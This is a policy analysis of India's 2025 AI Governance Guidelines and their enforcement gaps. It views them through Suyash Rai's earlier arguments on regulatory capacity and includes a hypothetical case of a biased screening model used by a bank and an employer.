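# Suyash Rai on India's AI Governance Guidelines

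## What do the guidelines say, and who is Suyash Rai?

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) are a non-binding policy framework for artificial intelligence. A committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, drafted them. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released them on 5 November 2025 under the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme launched in March 2024. The guidelines contain seven principles, recommendations in six areas, an action plan, and practical advice for companies and regulators. They create no offences and no new regulator. The committee concluded that India's existing laws could address many of AI's risks. Existing regulators in banking, telecoms, insurance and other fields would enforce those laws, and a few new bodies would coordinate the regulators.

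Suyash Rai is a researcher on Indian public institutions and a former fellow of Carnegie India, a policy research centre. He studies how well the Indian state does the jobs it gives itself. The guidelines rely on existing laws and regulators, so their success depends heavily on how well the state does those jobs.

### Drafting history

MeitY had earlier proposed a statute, the Digital India Act, which would have covered high-risk AI systems among many other things. It gave stakeholders a presentation on the Act in 2023, but had still not circulated a draft when Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, described the proposal.

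The guidelines grew out of a separate process that began in the same year. The government set up an advisory group on AI under its Principal Scientific Adviser, and the group formed a subcommittee on governance. Its members included Ravindran, Debjani Ghosh of the government think tank NITI Aayog, and Sharad Sharma, a co-founder of the technology think tank iSPIRT. The subcommittee published its report on 6 January 2025, according to the law firm AZB & Partners in *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines With Deliberate Focus On Enabling Innovation* (2025). The report proposed a technical secretariat, a database of AI incidents and an interministerial committee to coordinate AI policy, according to a brief from the National Bureau of Asian Research (2025). The final guidelines kept the committee and the database in altered form.

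MeitY put the report out for comment and received more than 2,500 submissions from government bodies, universities, think tanks, industry associations, companies and individuals. None of the six annexures to the guidelines summarises them, so it is hard to trace what the consultation changed. In *AI regulation report*, a column for the newspaper *Mint*, the lawyer Rahul Matthan (2025) found the recommendations largely uncontroversial but objected that the report relied too heavily on principles from the Global North. Six months later, MeitY appointed Matthan to the committee writing the final version. That committee took its principles from an Indian source, an August 2025 report on AI in finance by a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. Matthan's criticism may have prompted this change, but the sequence of events doesn't establish that it did.

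MeitY constituted the drafting committee in July 2025, with Ravindran as chair, and the guidelines came out about four months later. Five of the committee's eleven members held posts at MeitY or the IndiaAI Mission, and one came from the Department of Telecommunications. None came from a sectoral regulator, meaning an authority with legal powers over one industry, although the guidelines leave enforcement to these regulators.

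The guidelines had been public for three months by the time of the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, though some later accounts, including PIB's government backgrounder *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), date their release to the summit.

### Principles and recommendations

The document has four parts: principles, recommendations, an action plan, and practical advice. The committee called the principles "sutras", after the Sanskrit word for a short, memorable rule, and meant them to apply to every sector and kind of AI.

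| Sutra | What the committee meant by it |
|---|---|
| Trust is the Foundation | People need grounds to trust the technology, the organisations that build it, the institutions that supervise it and those who use it. |
| People First | Humans keep final control over AI systems as far as possible. |
| Innovation over Restraint | Responsible innovation takes priority over caution, other things being equal. |
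| Fairness & Equity | Developers design and test systems so that they do not discriminate, including against marginalised communities. |
| Accountability | Responsibility depends on the function a firm performs, the risk of harm and the due diligence expected of it. |
| Understandable by Design | Users and regulators get clear explanations of how a system works, to the extent technically feasible. |
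| Safety, Resilience & Sustainability | Systems detect anomalies and give early warnings, and developers favour smaller models that use fewer resources. |

"Innovation over Restraint" is the sutra that most needs to be read in full. The committee wrote, "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." Taken literally, this is a tie-breaker. Suppose a health regulator could either require prior approval for a diagnostic tool or let hospitals use it under close monitoring. The sutra favours monitoring if both options protect patients equally well, but it does not settle the matter if prior approval would prevent more harm, because other things are then not equal. The innovation must also be responsible, which the guidelines explain as maximising overall benefit while reducing potential harm.

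In practice the sutra probably has more influence than a tie-breaker would. Regulators seldom know in advance how much harm a new system will do, and when they have little evidence, two options can easily look equal. The fourth part also advises regulators to prioritise cases of real and present harm, or of threats to life, livelihood or well-being, and to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless necessary. So whoever wants a restriction has to justify it. The sutra's qualifying words are also easily lost in retelling. The key takeaways at the top of PIB's backgrounder leave them out and present the guidelines as putting innovation over restraint, though the full wording appears further down.

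The recommendations cover infrastructure, capacity building, policy and regulation, risk mitigation, accountability, and institutions. This is governance in a very broad sense, and much of it is industrial policy. Under infrastructure, the committee reported that the IndiaAI Mission was offering startups and researchers more than 38,000 graphics processors, chips used to train and run AI models, at subsidised rates. It wanted tax rebates and loans to help small firms adopt AI, and it wanted developers to build on India's digital public infrastructure, such as the Aadhaar identity system and the UPI payments network.

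Capacity building means training for citizens, small businesses and the state. The committee admitted that public officials and regulators "often do not have the technical grounding" to evaluate AI purchases, manage risks or oversee responsible deployment, even though they are among the people the rest of the plan puts in charge.

To mitigate risks, the committee proposed voluntary commitments by industry and a classification of risks specific to India, which would draw on a national database of AI incidents. It also favored what it called "techno-legal" measures, which build a legal requirement into the software itself. One example is an Indian data-sharing system, first used in finance, in which data moves only with a digital token recording the person's consent. The committee acknowledged that, when this approach is applied to AI training, privacy-enhancing technology can somewhat reduce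 a model's performance, and that the system is of little use after training.

The guidelines favour graded liability, under which a firm's responsibility would depend on its role, the risk involved and the care it took. Their main institutional recommendation is a permanent AI Governance Group to coordinate policy across government, advised by an expert committee and the AI Safety Institute. The action plan divides all this into short-term, medium-term and long-term work but gives no dates.

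### Existing laws instead of an AI act

The committee held that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", given its current assessment of the risks. It proposed regulating the applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. It argued that existing law already forbids most harmful applications, whatever tool the wrongdoer uses, so India should enforce that law and amend it where it has gaps.

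An annexure to the guidelines matches harms to statutes. Someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake, a realistic fake image, video or recording, may violate the criminal code and the Information Technology Act. A company that advertises its AI service misleadingly comes under the Consumer Protection Act. The annexure lists four separate statutes for discrimination by AI recruitment tools, on disability, on transgender persons, on wages, and on atrocities against Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, but does not explain how a rejected applicant would use them.

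The approach works best where a law forbids an outcome. A law against impersonation, for example, applies whether or not the impersonator uses AI. The approach works less well where a law sorts businesses into categories that predate the technology. The committee's example was Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, which shields "intermediaries" from liability for other people's unlawful content if they do not initiate its transmission, choose its recipients or modify it. The Act defines intermediaries broadly enough to include telecom companies, search engines and cyber cafes. But a system that writes its own text in response to a user fits the definition badly, and the committee thought that the immunity would not extend to many such systems. It recommended amending the Act to settle how the law classifies AI systems and who is liable for what.

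The committee also found other gaps. Indian law restricts prenatal sex determination to prevent sex-selective abortion, and the committee wanted that law reviewed because AI models that read radiology images could reveal the sex of a foetus. Copyright law allows limited copying for private and non-commercial research, which may not cover much of modern AI training. The committee left that question mostly to another government committee. The annexure cites the Digital Personal Data Protection Act against the use of personal data without consent. Parliament passed the Act in August 2023, but it was not yet in force when the committee wrote because the government had not issued the rules that would bring it into effect.

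The decision against a new law was provisional from the start, and the action plan lists new laws among its long-term items. The government repeated its position to the upper house of parliament on 19 December 2025. But on 11 June 2026 the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, indicated in an interview that India might govern AI differently after all (Nadkarni, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, 2026). In October he promised a consultation paper on AI regulations within 30 days, while maintaining that a law alone could not regulate AI (Aryan, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, 2026). *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on 23 October he said the risks now warranted a law, without explaining why he had changed his position. The consultation paper is late, which MeitY has attributed to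 developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 6 December 2026).

### What "non-binding" means for a company

No authority can fine a company for ignoring the guidelines, which do not require companies to get a licence or register their models. Under the guidelines, regulators also cannot punish a company for declining to publish the transparency report that the committee recommends. The recommendations use stronger verbs, such as "mandate" and "impose", but these are proposals for what the government should do later. *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing* (Sinha, 2025) describes the framework as focused largely on industry self-regulation.

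Other laws still bind the same company. For example, a firm that uses an AI model to decide who gets a loan must follow the Reserve Bank's 2022 digital lending guidelines, which require transparency, consent and accountability in automated decisions. Cybersecurity directions also require the firm to keep its logs for 180 days and to report a break-in to the national cybersecurity agency within six hours. These duties predate MeitY's AI guidelines and don't depend on them.

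A prudent company would read the guidelines anyway. The committee expected some voluntary measures to become mandatory as the industry matures, with sectoral regulators enforcing them, and under graded liability a firm's record of due diligence would affect how much blame it bears. Dahiya, in *Why India's New AI Guidelines Matter to Every Business*, argues on similar lines that the document will reshape compliance both for firms that build AI and for those that merely use it. Sector-specific texts have begun to appear. On 30 October 2026 the telecom regulator released draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecommunication systems, as Shishir Kumar Rai (2026), in *TRAI & AI*, reported. (That author is not Suyash Rai.)

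### Suyash Rai

Rai worked in finance before turning to public institutions. He studied computer science and then management, and worked as a manager at ICICI Bank, a large private bank, and at the Dvara Trust, then known as the IFMR Trust. He later became a fellow at the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy, where he worked on financial regulation, infrastructure regulation, fiscal management and public administration. He then moved to Carnegie India, which he has since left, according to his Carnegie Endowment profile page, *Suyash Rai*.

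At Carnegie India he studied the politics of economic reform and the performance of public institutions, mainly in the financial sector, the fiscal system and infrastructure. He and Anirudh Burman wrote for a monthly newsletter, *Ideas and Institutions*, which has since closed. A typical issue, *Freeing up Cantonments for Urban Growth* (Rai and Burman 2023), pairs an essay on the government's move to do away with military cantonments in cities, and how that would affect urban land markets, with a review of two papers on democratic backsliding. He has also written on data protection, the closest of these topics to AI.

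Two of his government appointments relate to systems that the guidelines rely on. He sat on a finance ministry committee that worked on a code for the resolution of financial firms, the orderly handling of a bank or insurer that fails. Such a code has to specify who may step in, when, and with what powers. He also served on a committee on the pricing of Aadhaar-based services for the authority that runs the Aadhaar identity system.

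The drafting committee gave "constraints on regulatory capacity" as one reason India needs a coordinated effort across government. Regulatory capacity means the staff, skills, money and procedures an authority needs to apply its rules. To build skills, the committee recommended training programmes for officials and regulators, and asked for adequate resources for the AI Safety Institute. Institutional design and administrative processes also affect what an authority can do, and Carnegie Endowment lists both among the lenses through which Rai studies the Indian state.

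## What does Rai think makes regulation work, and what do the guidelines get right?

Rai does not appear to have published any commentary on the guidelines. His author page on The Leap Blog (2013), an Indian economics and policy blog, lists 21 posts from 2012 to December 2024, and none is about AI governance. His closest work is a 2018 argument about data protection, which deals with the same problem of how much a state with weak regulators should attempt when governing a new technology.

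In 2017 India's Supreme Court held that the constitution protects privacy, and four of the nine judges urged the government to set up a data protection regime. A government committee led by the retired judge B. N. Srikrishna then published a white paper that leaned towards a comprehensive law, with many individual rights and a powerful Data Protection Authority to enforce them. Many commenters wanted even more. But Rai told the committee, in *Comments on the White Paper of the Committee of Experts*, that a law would not protect anyone's data by itself, and that India already had many ambitious laws that had not led to the expected outcomes. He reworked the submission into an essay, *A Pragmatic Approach to Data Protection* (2018), where he wrote that "for good outcomes, implementation matters more than what the law promises."

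### Capacity before ambition

Rai started from the World Bank's 2016 measure of regulatory quality. India ranked 123rd of 209 countries and territories, while almost all the countries whose laws the white paper cited most often ranked near the top. He warned that such indices are not precise, but his argument depends only on the weaker claim that India can copy Britain's data protection law without acquiring a regulator like Britain's.

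He then asked what kind of work the new authority would do, drawing on the development scholars Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who sort public tasks by how much judgment each decision takes and how many decisions there are. Setting interest rates takes a lot of judgment, but a few capable people can do it. Aadhaar enrolment needs an enormous workforce following set steps. The hardest tasks require judgment in very many cases, and Rai put much of data protection among them. For example, a wealth manager collects a lot of personal data for good reasons, and someone has to decide whether each item is necessary. Outside auditors would not remove the problem, because the regulator would still have to judge their audits.

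Supervising AI looks at least as hard on both counts. It takes judgment to decide whether a hospital's diagnostic model is accurate enough or a lender's model treats applicants fairly, and India has many hospitals and lenders to supervise.

Rai's main device was a grid that sets a regulator's capacity against its mandate, meaning the jurisdiction and responsibilities that the law gives it.

| | Narrow mandate | Broad mandate |
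|---|---|---|
| Low capacity | Where a new regulator should start | Where a new regulator will probably fail |
| High capacity | Where it arrives once it can do its limited job | Where it can go later, after it has shown that it can solve problems |

Rai thought a new regulator with a broad mandate would fail in stages. Demands arrive faster than it can hire and train people, so it spends its time coping and never builds the skills it lacks. It still has to justify its existence, so it copies the outward forms of a good regulator and follows procedures without much concern for results. Eventually it may turn to bans and disproportionate penalties to look effective. A data protection authority might also build its own surveillance system in the name of monitoring compliance. Rai thought the government could not easily retreat, because taking protections away is politically difficult, so he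 preferred to start with a small law that parliament could extend.

This is a good argument against giving a new AI regulator authority over the whole economy, but a weaker one for relying on the regulators India already has. In the submission, Rai observed that Indian laws often deal with the mismatch between capacity and mandate by leaving a regulator's objectives vague. The regulator then chooses what to work on, and nobody can hold it to account for the rest. He gave the example of the Reserve Bank, arguing that consumer protection in banking was weak despite the sector's long history, and that the law gave the Reserve Bank no clear set of protections to uphold. The guidelines rely on it to supervise AI in finance. It has far more staff and experience than a new agency would, but on Rai's account it has not always used them to protect customers.

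### What rules cost, and who should hold rights

Rules also change how people behave. Rai thought this was a particular problem for data protection because the amount of personal data isn't fixed. If people believe that a regulator will protect them, they may share more data with more companies, and the regulator's job grows. Economists call this moral hazard. Bank depositors also take less care in choosing a bank because the state supervises all of them. But a banking regulator decides who may open a bank, and no authority has similar control over who may offer a mobile app.

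So Rai wanted users to take most of the responsibility, through informed consent. The regulator would make sure companies explained what they were doing and did only what users had agreed to. It would concentrate on essential services such as healthcare, education and finance, then on social media. People who gave their data to games would have to live with the consequences. He made an exception for data security, where he accepted preventive rules because users cannot assess a company's security and a breach can do significant harm.

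User responsibility would not apply well to AI. A job applicant rejected by a screening model did not choose the model, and being more careful would not have helped. Rai's exception fits AI much better, because patients cannot assess a diagnostic model any more than they can assess a hospital's computer security, and the possible harm is at least as serious. Applying his test consistently would probably lead to binding preventive rules for some uses of AI, which is more than the guidelines offer.

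He was also wary of turning every protection into a right. A right, as he understood it, lets each person call on the state's coercive power whatever the cost and however small the problem. He would have given individuals a right to informed consent, along with rights to find out whether a company held their data, to see it and to correct it, for a regulated fee. He would have made most other protections no more than targets for the regulator. If people had an individual right against unwanted marketing calls, for example, the regulator would have to pursue each complaint, and the people best placed to complain would benefit most. A target would instead have the regulator set standards for marketers that reduce the number of unwanted calls overall.

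Rai came closest to discussing AI when he opposed a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. The white paper's examples included a person whom a system wrongly identified as an IRA leader, and people who lost jobs, driving licences or voting rights because they were misidentified. Rai replied that these were genuine mistakes, which nobody had an incentive to make, and doubted that they justified a general right. He suggested giving the regulator limited powers to improve outcomes and having it intervene only above a certain threshold.

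This is the least convincing part of the essay. A company with no reason to cause a mistake may still have little reason to fix it. If a lender's model wrongly turns down a creditworthy borrower, the lender loses some interest, but the borrower may lose a house. Voting rights are not a market matter, so market incentives don't protect them. A model can also discriminate without making what the lender would call a mistake, if the pattern it uses predicts repayment. Rai's worry about capacity is still reasonable, since an authority that had to re-examine every disputed decision would soon have a backlog it couldn't clear. A right to have the company itself review the decision would put most of the work on the company, though somebody would have to check that the reviews were real.

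### When the government is the one that needs regulating

Rai thought that data protection was in one way more important in government than in business, because people hand over much of their data to the state under threat of coercion. He also thought it was harder to enforce in government, because a fine on a ministry ultimately falls on taxpayers and criminal cases against civil servants are often difficult to start. He accepted that the law should in principle apply equally to both sectors, but wanted extra tools for public bodies. The government could appoint the Data Protection Authority to advise them, review their policies and supervise audits. The Authority's representatives could also sit on the boards of organisations that hold a lot of personal data, such as the one that runs Aadhaar. That might catch mistakes early, but it would also make the regulator partly responsible for decisions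 that it later had to audit.

Anyone who writes an AI law for India, which the government began to consider in 2026, will face the same problem. In *From Guidelines to Law*, Pattanaik (2026) argues that such a law should hold the state to the same standard as business. Rai would have agreed with the principle in 2018, at least for data protection. His point about fines suggests that a police force using facial recognition would need a different kind of enforcement from a shop using it, even if both were held to the same standard.

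### Does it make sense to rely on existing laws?

The guidelines come closest to Rai's thinking in their use of sectoral regulators. He asked whether a data protection authority should be able to ban a payment company that the Reserve Bank had licensed, and whether it would understand the wider effects of a ban. He suggested that the authority write standards in consultation with the sectoral regulators, who would then enforce them during routine supervision. He admitted this was not a "clean" solution, but it would avoid conflicts and free the authority to work on sectors that had no regulator. The drafting committee's plan for AI divides the work similarly, and Rai's reasons are good reasons for it.

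His plan, however, depended on a statute. He wanted parliament to give the new authority a narrow job, a board with a majority of independent members, and rules for its funding, investigations and penalties. The authority would have had to publish every comment on a draft regulation and give a reasoned response. The guidelines provide no such statute for AI. In his essay, Rai thought weak regulators were a reason to have a short law rather than no law.

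The guidelines' defenders argue more directly for relying on existing law. Nadkarni quotes S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, as saying that the ministry's focus "remains on using existing legislation wherever possible." The Internet Governance Project's *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025), a comment on the January 2025 draft, argues that most problems attributed to AI are old problems of digital information and communications policy with some new features, and that governments should work out how to apply existing principles to them before inventing new principles for AI in general. For example, gender discrimination is already illegal in India, so a person could use existing law to challenge an AI application that discriminates against women.

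That is right but incomplete. Its advantage is that a woman who suffers discrimination does not have to establish that the software counts as AI before the law protects her. But the Internet Governance Project adds the condition that someone must be able to prove the discrimination. A rejected applicant usually sees only the decision about her. To show a pattern, she would need the results for other applicants and perhaps access to the model, and the employer or its supplier holds both. A law against discrimination can therefore cover AI and still be very hard to use. The remedy might be fairly small, such as a duty to keep records and disclose them when someone brings a claim, which is the kind of narrow obligation that Rai's reasoning would allow.

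Matthan, who later helped to draft the guidelines, defended light regulation on economic grounds. In Mint's *The Report on AI Regulation*, he praised the January 2025 draft for "the right mix of agile governance and light-touch supervision," but objected to its borrowed principles because they could stifle innovation and hold back India's AI industry. Caution can do harm that is easy to overlook. If a good diagnostic tool takes two years to approve, the patients it would have helped in that time go without it and will probably never know.

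The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights organisation, thinks the guidelines go much too far in this direction. It objected in The Wire that "innovation over restraint" puts speed of deployment ahead of precaution and rights-based safeguards. During the consultations, it had asked for a constitutional grounding, stronger protections against surveillance and discrimination, and binding duties for high-risk AI. Instead, it said, the guidelines rely heavily on voluntary self-regulation and existing laws, even when the state uses AI in welfare, policing and digital public infrastructure.

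This is too strong as a reading of the sutra alone, because it ignores the qualifying words. But it is much closer to the truth about how the whole framework would operate. If most systems need no approval and most new duties are voluntary, a system goes into use unless somebody finds a reason to stop it. This amounts to a presumption in favour of deployment, even with the sutra's qualifying words.

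Whether the presumption is bad depends on the system. People annoyed by a chatbot's poor travel advice can stop using it. But if a welfare system wrongly removes a family from a ration list, they may go without food for weeks before anyone corrects the mistake, and they can't turn to another government for help. Matthan's argument is persuasive for systems like the chatbot, while the foundation's is persuasive for systems like the welfare one. The guidelines would have been better if they had set binding duties for welfare systems of this kind, which need not have slowed down chatbots.

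Malhotra (2025), in *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work*, credits the drafters with building trust and inclusion into the framework. Those are worthwhile aims, but a company can share them and still cut corners when a competitor does. The Law School Policy Review (2026) points out that non-binding rules need strong enforcement, a culture of compliance and institutions able to monitor what companies do. It adds that India has struggled with enforcement and has seen low compliance when obligations are voluntary. Weak capacity is therefore a problem for the guidelines as well as for an ambitious AI act. A presumption in favour of deployment is reasonable only if someone is likely to notice any harm early and has the power to stop it.

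## Where are the gaps in the proposed bodies and in enforcement?

None of the three main bodies in the guidelines could order a company to stop using a harmful AI system. The AI Governance Group (AIGG) would coordinate policy, the Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) would advise it, and the AI Safety Institute (AISI) would test systems and draft standards. Enforcement would stay with ministries and sectoral regulators, whose existing powers are strong in banking but weak or missing in some other fields, so a person's protection depends heavily on who is using the AI.

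### The three bodies

| | AIGG | TPEC | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership and members | Chair: the government's Principal Scientific Adviser. Members: five ministries and departments, seven regulators and similar bodies, two advisory bodies | Experts in AI research, engineering, law, public administration and national security | An existing institute under the IndiaAI Mission, with a proposed secretariat |
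| Main tasks | Coordinate policy, study risks and legal gaps, promote AI in key sectors | Brief the AIGG on new capabilities, risks, foreign policy and diplomacy | Test systems, draft standards, train officials, report on risks and industry compliance |
| Statute | None proposed | None proposed | None proposed |
| Budget | No figure | No figure | "Adequate resources", but no figure |
| Power to demand information | None proposed | None proposed | None proposed |
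| Power to give orders or impose penalties | None proposed, though it may issue guidelines | None proposed | None proposed, though it may issue guidance |

The committee wanted the AIGG to be small, but its suggested membership has 14 institutions, with room for more regulators. A coordinator without legal powers can still be useful. For example, a deepfake of a company's chairman that pushes up its share price could concern the securities regulator, the police and MeitY, and someone has to make sure they don't all leave it to each other. But the committee called the AIGG a "decision-making body" without saying whether its decisions would bind a regulator. If the Reserve Bank and the Data Protection Board disagreed about what a lender may do with customers' data, the AIGG could perhaps do no more than bring them together.

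The committee expected the AISI to report on industry compliance, but a company could refuse to let it examine a model. The institute would then learn most about the companies that cooperate, which are probably not the ones that most need scrutiny.

The AIGG would also have to both promote AI and hold companies accountable for the harm it causes, as MeitY must. These aims conflict when, for example, a popular product turns out to be unsafe.

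The AIGG would have a broad mandate, no statute, and members drawn from official bodies, which is close to the opposite of what Rai recommended for data protection in 2018. By his reasoning, the remedy would be a short law giving the AIGG a few specific tasks, such as deciding which regulator handles a disputed case and publishing its reasons.

Rai's prediction of how a weak regulator fails applies less well to the AIGG, because the AIGG couldn't impose the bans and penalties he feared. It is more likely to hold meetings and publish guidance without anyone checking whether companies have changed what they do.

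### What the regulators would enforce

The committee wanted sectoral regulators to monitor harm, issue guidance and enforce the law in their own fields. It lists regulators for banking, securities, insurance, telecoms and health, but none for hiring. Its wider table of responsible ministries also leaves out the labour ministry, although the annexures mention discrimination by recruitment tools. The table is only illustrative, so the government could add the ministry, but the ministry's inspectors would still need to be trained to examine a recruitment model.

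Another gap is in oversight of the state's own use of AI. Amber Sinha, who writes on technology and law, objects that the government has given facial recognition in public services "a wide berth" while singling out deepfakes for regulation. Under the committee's plan, the home ministry would supervise AI in policing, including systems used by the several police forces it runs itself.

Sinha's main complaint is that the committee blamed weak enforcement on a lack of predictable and timely action, then offered little beyond "homilies" about vigilance. This is mostly right. The committee did propose a master circular, a single document listing the rules that apply to AI, which would help companies that want to comply. It would do much less to make unwilling companies comply, because the committee set no deadlines for investigations and did not ask regulators to publish how many cases they open.

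Sinha is also right about liability. The committee favoured graded liability, but one of its recommendations is to "recommend principles for attributing liability", which leaves the main question for later. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic model, changes its settings, and misses a patient's cancer. The developer may blame the settings, and the hospital may blame the model. Graded liability suggests that each should bear a share, but it doesn't settle how large the shares should be or whether the patient must sue both. Sinha describes the proposal as a graded system of penalties, which is narrower than "liability". This matters to the patient because a penalty usually goes to the state, while compensation would go to her.

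The committee also noted that the Reserve Bank's AI committee had recommended that financial regulators be "tolerant" of first-time or one-off errors, but left the decision to each regulator and insisted on the rule of law. Tolerance makes sense for a careful firm that makes a small mistake, and it may encourage firms to admit mistakes early. But even a lender's first fault in a credit model can affect thousands of applicants before anyone finds it.

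### Can voluntary measures fill the gap?

For companies, the guidelines rely mainly on codes of practice, technical standards, transparency reports and self-certification. Instead of penalties, the committee proposed rewards such as government certification, technical help, and access to sandboxes, which are supervised trials with some legal immunity. It also expected competitors, civil society groups and parliamentary committees to put pressure on companies. It suggested MeitY might publish a compliance schedule within nine to twelve months, a period that ended in November 2026.

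The Internet Freedom Foundation, writing in The Wire, called this approach "trust but verify later". Regulators can verify later only if companies keep good records now, and the guidelines create no general duty to keep them. A regulator that decides in 2028 to investigate a hiring model from 2026 may find that the company has replaced the model and deleted its results.

Shefali Malhotra, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, argues that voluntary measures might work if the market is competitive, innovation serves public goals, risk assessment is thorough, independent auditors check what companies disclose, and people who are harmed can get redress. Malhotra's criticism is more useful than Sinha's to a government that wants to keep the framework, because the government could act on most of these conditions, while Sinha mostly criticizes what the committee left undecided.

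Competition matters because a bad reputation does less harm to a company whose customers have nowhere else to go. Malhotra cites a study by the Competition Commission of India that found that a handful of large firms dominate several levels of the country's AI industry, and that also found practices such as exclusive partnerships. This is a good reason to doubt that market pressure will be enough. Even a competitive market would do little for a rejected job applicant, though, because the software company's customer is the employer, not the applicant.

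Malhotra's historical evidence is mixed. One example is the US government's voluntary AI pledges. *MIT Technology Review* found in 2024 that companies had done more to test their systems with simulated attacks and to watermark their output, but had done badly on consumer protection, on the use of personal data without consent and on environmental damage. This fits the worry that companies keep the promises that suit them. The Indian examples, which include the Satyam accounting fraud and the Nirav Modi bank fraud, instead suggest that fraud can go undetected even under binding rules. Satyam was a listed company with outside auditors, and Modi's fraud went through a state-owned bank supervised by the Reserve Bank, but the people responsible for checking did not catch either fraud in time.

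So neither binding rules nor mandatory audits would be enough. Malhotra recognises this and asks for clear audit rules and independent oversight of the auditors. Rai had a similar concern in 2018. The government would do better to require audits for a few high-risk uses and check some of those audits properly than to require audits everywhere and not read them.

The committee proposed a national database of AI incidents that would collect reports from smaller databases run by regulators and other authorised bodies. Individuals and companies could report harm, and companies could do so confidentially and without the threat of penalties. Malhotra wants reporting to be mandatory and public. Voluntary reporting will miss many incidents, especially at companies with the most to hide, but having to publish every error gives companies a reason not to look for errors.

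The best answer is probably to treat serious harm differently from near misses. The government could require companies to report deaths, major injuries and wrongful losses of benefits, and could publish those cases without naming patients or claimants. Near misses could go into the confidential system that the committee proposed. India already requires companies to report cybersecurity incidents, so such a narrow duty would have a precedent.

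Malhotra would also widen risk assessment to cover job losses, environmental damage, the loss of democratic oversight, and cultural and psychological harm. These risks are real, but assessing them all would require a lot of judgment from officials who, the committee says, often lack the technical knowledge. Rai's reasons for starting small are persuasive here, because officials can count wrongful refusals of a ration card but have no agreed way to measure AI's effect on culture.

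Malhotra goes slightly too far in claiming that the committee left grievances entirely to the companies that use AI. It recommended that the government "mandate" complaint procedures, and asked for channels that are easy to find, available in several languages and reasonably quick. It also expected regulators to handle grievances in their own fields. But it did not set out what would make a complaint worth filing: who would hear it, what a successful complainant would get, and how she could appeal if the company ignored her.

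### A hypothetical case: one biased model, two users

In a hypothetical case, a software company sells a model that predicts how reliable a person will be. The model has learned from old records to mark people down for gaps in employment, which hurts women who stopped work to raise children. A bank uses it to screen loan applicants, and an employer then buys it to shortlist candidates.

The Reserve Bank has most of the powers it would need to deal with the bank. Under the Banking Regulation Act, it can inspect the bank, demand information, order it to change its practices, and fine it. Its 2003 fair practices code for lenders forbids discrimination by sex, caste or religion. The Reserve Bank has little direct authority over the software company, so it would have to regulate the model through the bank.

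The bank could reply that the model is never given an applicant's sex and only counts years out of work. It is debatable whether the code covers a neutral rule with an unequal effect, and the Reserve Bank would do well to settle this before a case arises. A rejected applicant would also have trouble bringing a case. The Reserve Bank's 2021 ombudsman scheme excluded complaints about a bank's commercial judgment, and a bank would probably describe refusing a loan as such a judgment. Much would depend on whether the Reserve Bank's own supervisors compared approval rates for men and women.

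The employer has less to worry about. The Code on Wages, which forbids sex discrimination in recruitment, came into force on 21 November 2025, 16 days after the guidelines came out. State governments provide the inspectors for most private employers. These inspectors can demand records, but one who is used to checking wage registers may not know which ones to ask for. They can also direct the employer to comply, but they generally have to give it a chance to do so before prosecuting a first offence, for which the maximum fine is 20,000 rupees, a little over $200.

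The difference would be larger if the model marked people down for their religion. The Reserve Bank's code would still apply to the bank, but none of the four statutes the committee listed for hiring covers religion, so the employer might face no penalty for using the same software.

The Data Protection Board could in principle investigate both users. The data protection act requires companies to keep personal data accurate and complete when they use it to make decisions about people. But the women's employment gaps are real, so the data could be accurate and the decisions still unfair. Most companies' duties under the act were also due to begin only 18 months after the government issued the rules in November 2025.

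The case also shows how the AIGG could be useful. The Reserve Bank might discover the bias and make the bank drop the model, but the employer could keep using it because the guidelines don't require the Reserve Bank to warn a state labour department. The AISI could test the model only if the software company agreed. Requiring regulators to share such findings would impose little burden. Letting the AISI demand access to a model after a regulator has found a serious fault would also help, and this power would be much narrower than general authority over AI companies.

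### What the government set up in 2026

In April 2026 the government created a coordinating body, the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), somewhat different from the one the committee had proposed. The official description is in *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)*, from the national e-governance division (NeGD). The group carries out recommendations from both the guidelines and the government's Economic Survey, according to Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy*.

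The electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, chairs the AIGEG, as Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw* reported on 16 April. The committee had wanted the Principal Scientific Adviser to chair it. A minister can more easily get other ministries to act, so the change may make the group more effective. It also puts the group under the minister responsible for promoting AI.

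The change in membership is harder to defend. The committee had suggested seats for the Reserve Bank, the telecom regulator and others, but Nadkarni lists no sectoral regulators among the AIGEG's members. The group is supposed to coordinate these regulators, and they are the ones who would know if a bank's lending model had gone wrong. The group can consult them, but as members they could put a problem on the agenda without waiting to be invited.

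The government then set up TPEC, which Digital India's *Government Constitutes Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* describes as a standing advisory body for the AIGEG. Its members include academics, among them Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the drafting committee, and representatives of three industry associations. Industry should have a say because it knows things about AI that officials don't. MeitY's minister now chairs the AIGEG, and MeitY's secretary, its top civil servant, chairs TPEC, so neither chair is well placed to point out the ministry's mistakes. Rai's idea of an independent majority would be a good remedy, even for a body that only gives advice.

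Policy Circle's *AI regulation* identifies weak governance capacity and unclear institutional design as the main challenges for AI regulation in India. The AIGEG has made the design somewhat clearer, because one minister is now in charge of coordination, but it has not given the regulators more staff or skills.

### Sector rules and a possible law

The telecom regulator's draft guidelines of 30 October 2026, which Shishir Kumar Rai described, are the best evidence so far that the sectoral approach can work. The regulator already has statutory powers to demand information from telecom companies and give them directions, so it has some means of turning advice into orders if voluntary practice proves inadequate. But even this established regulator issued its draft almost a year after MeitY's guidelines, and hiring has no comparable regulator to write one.

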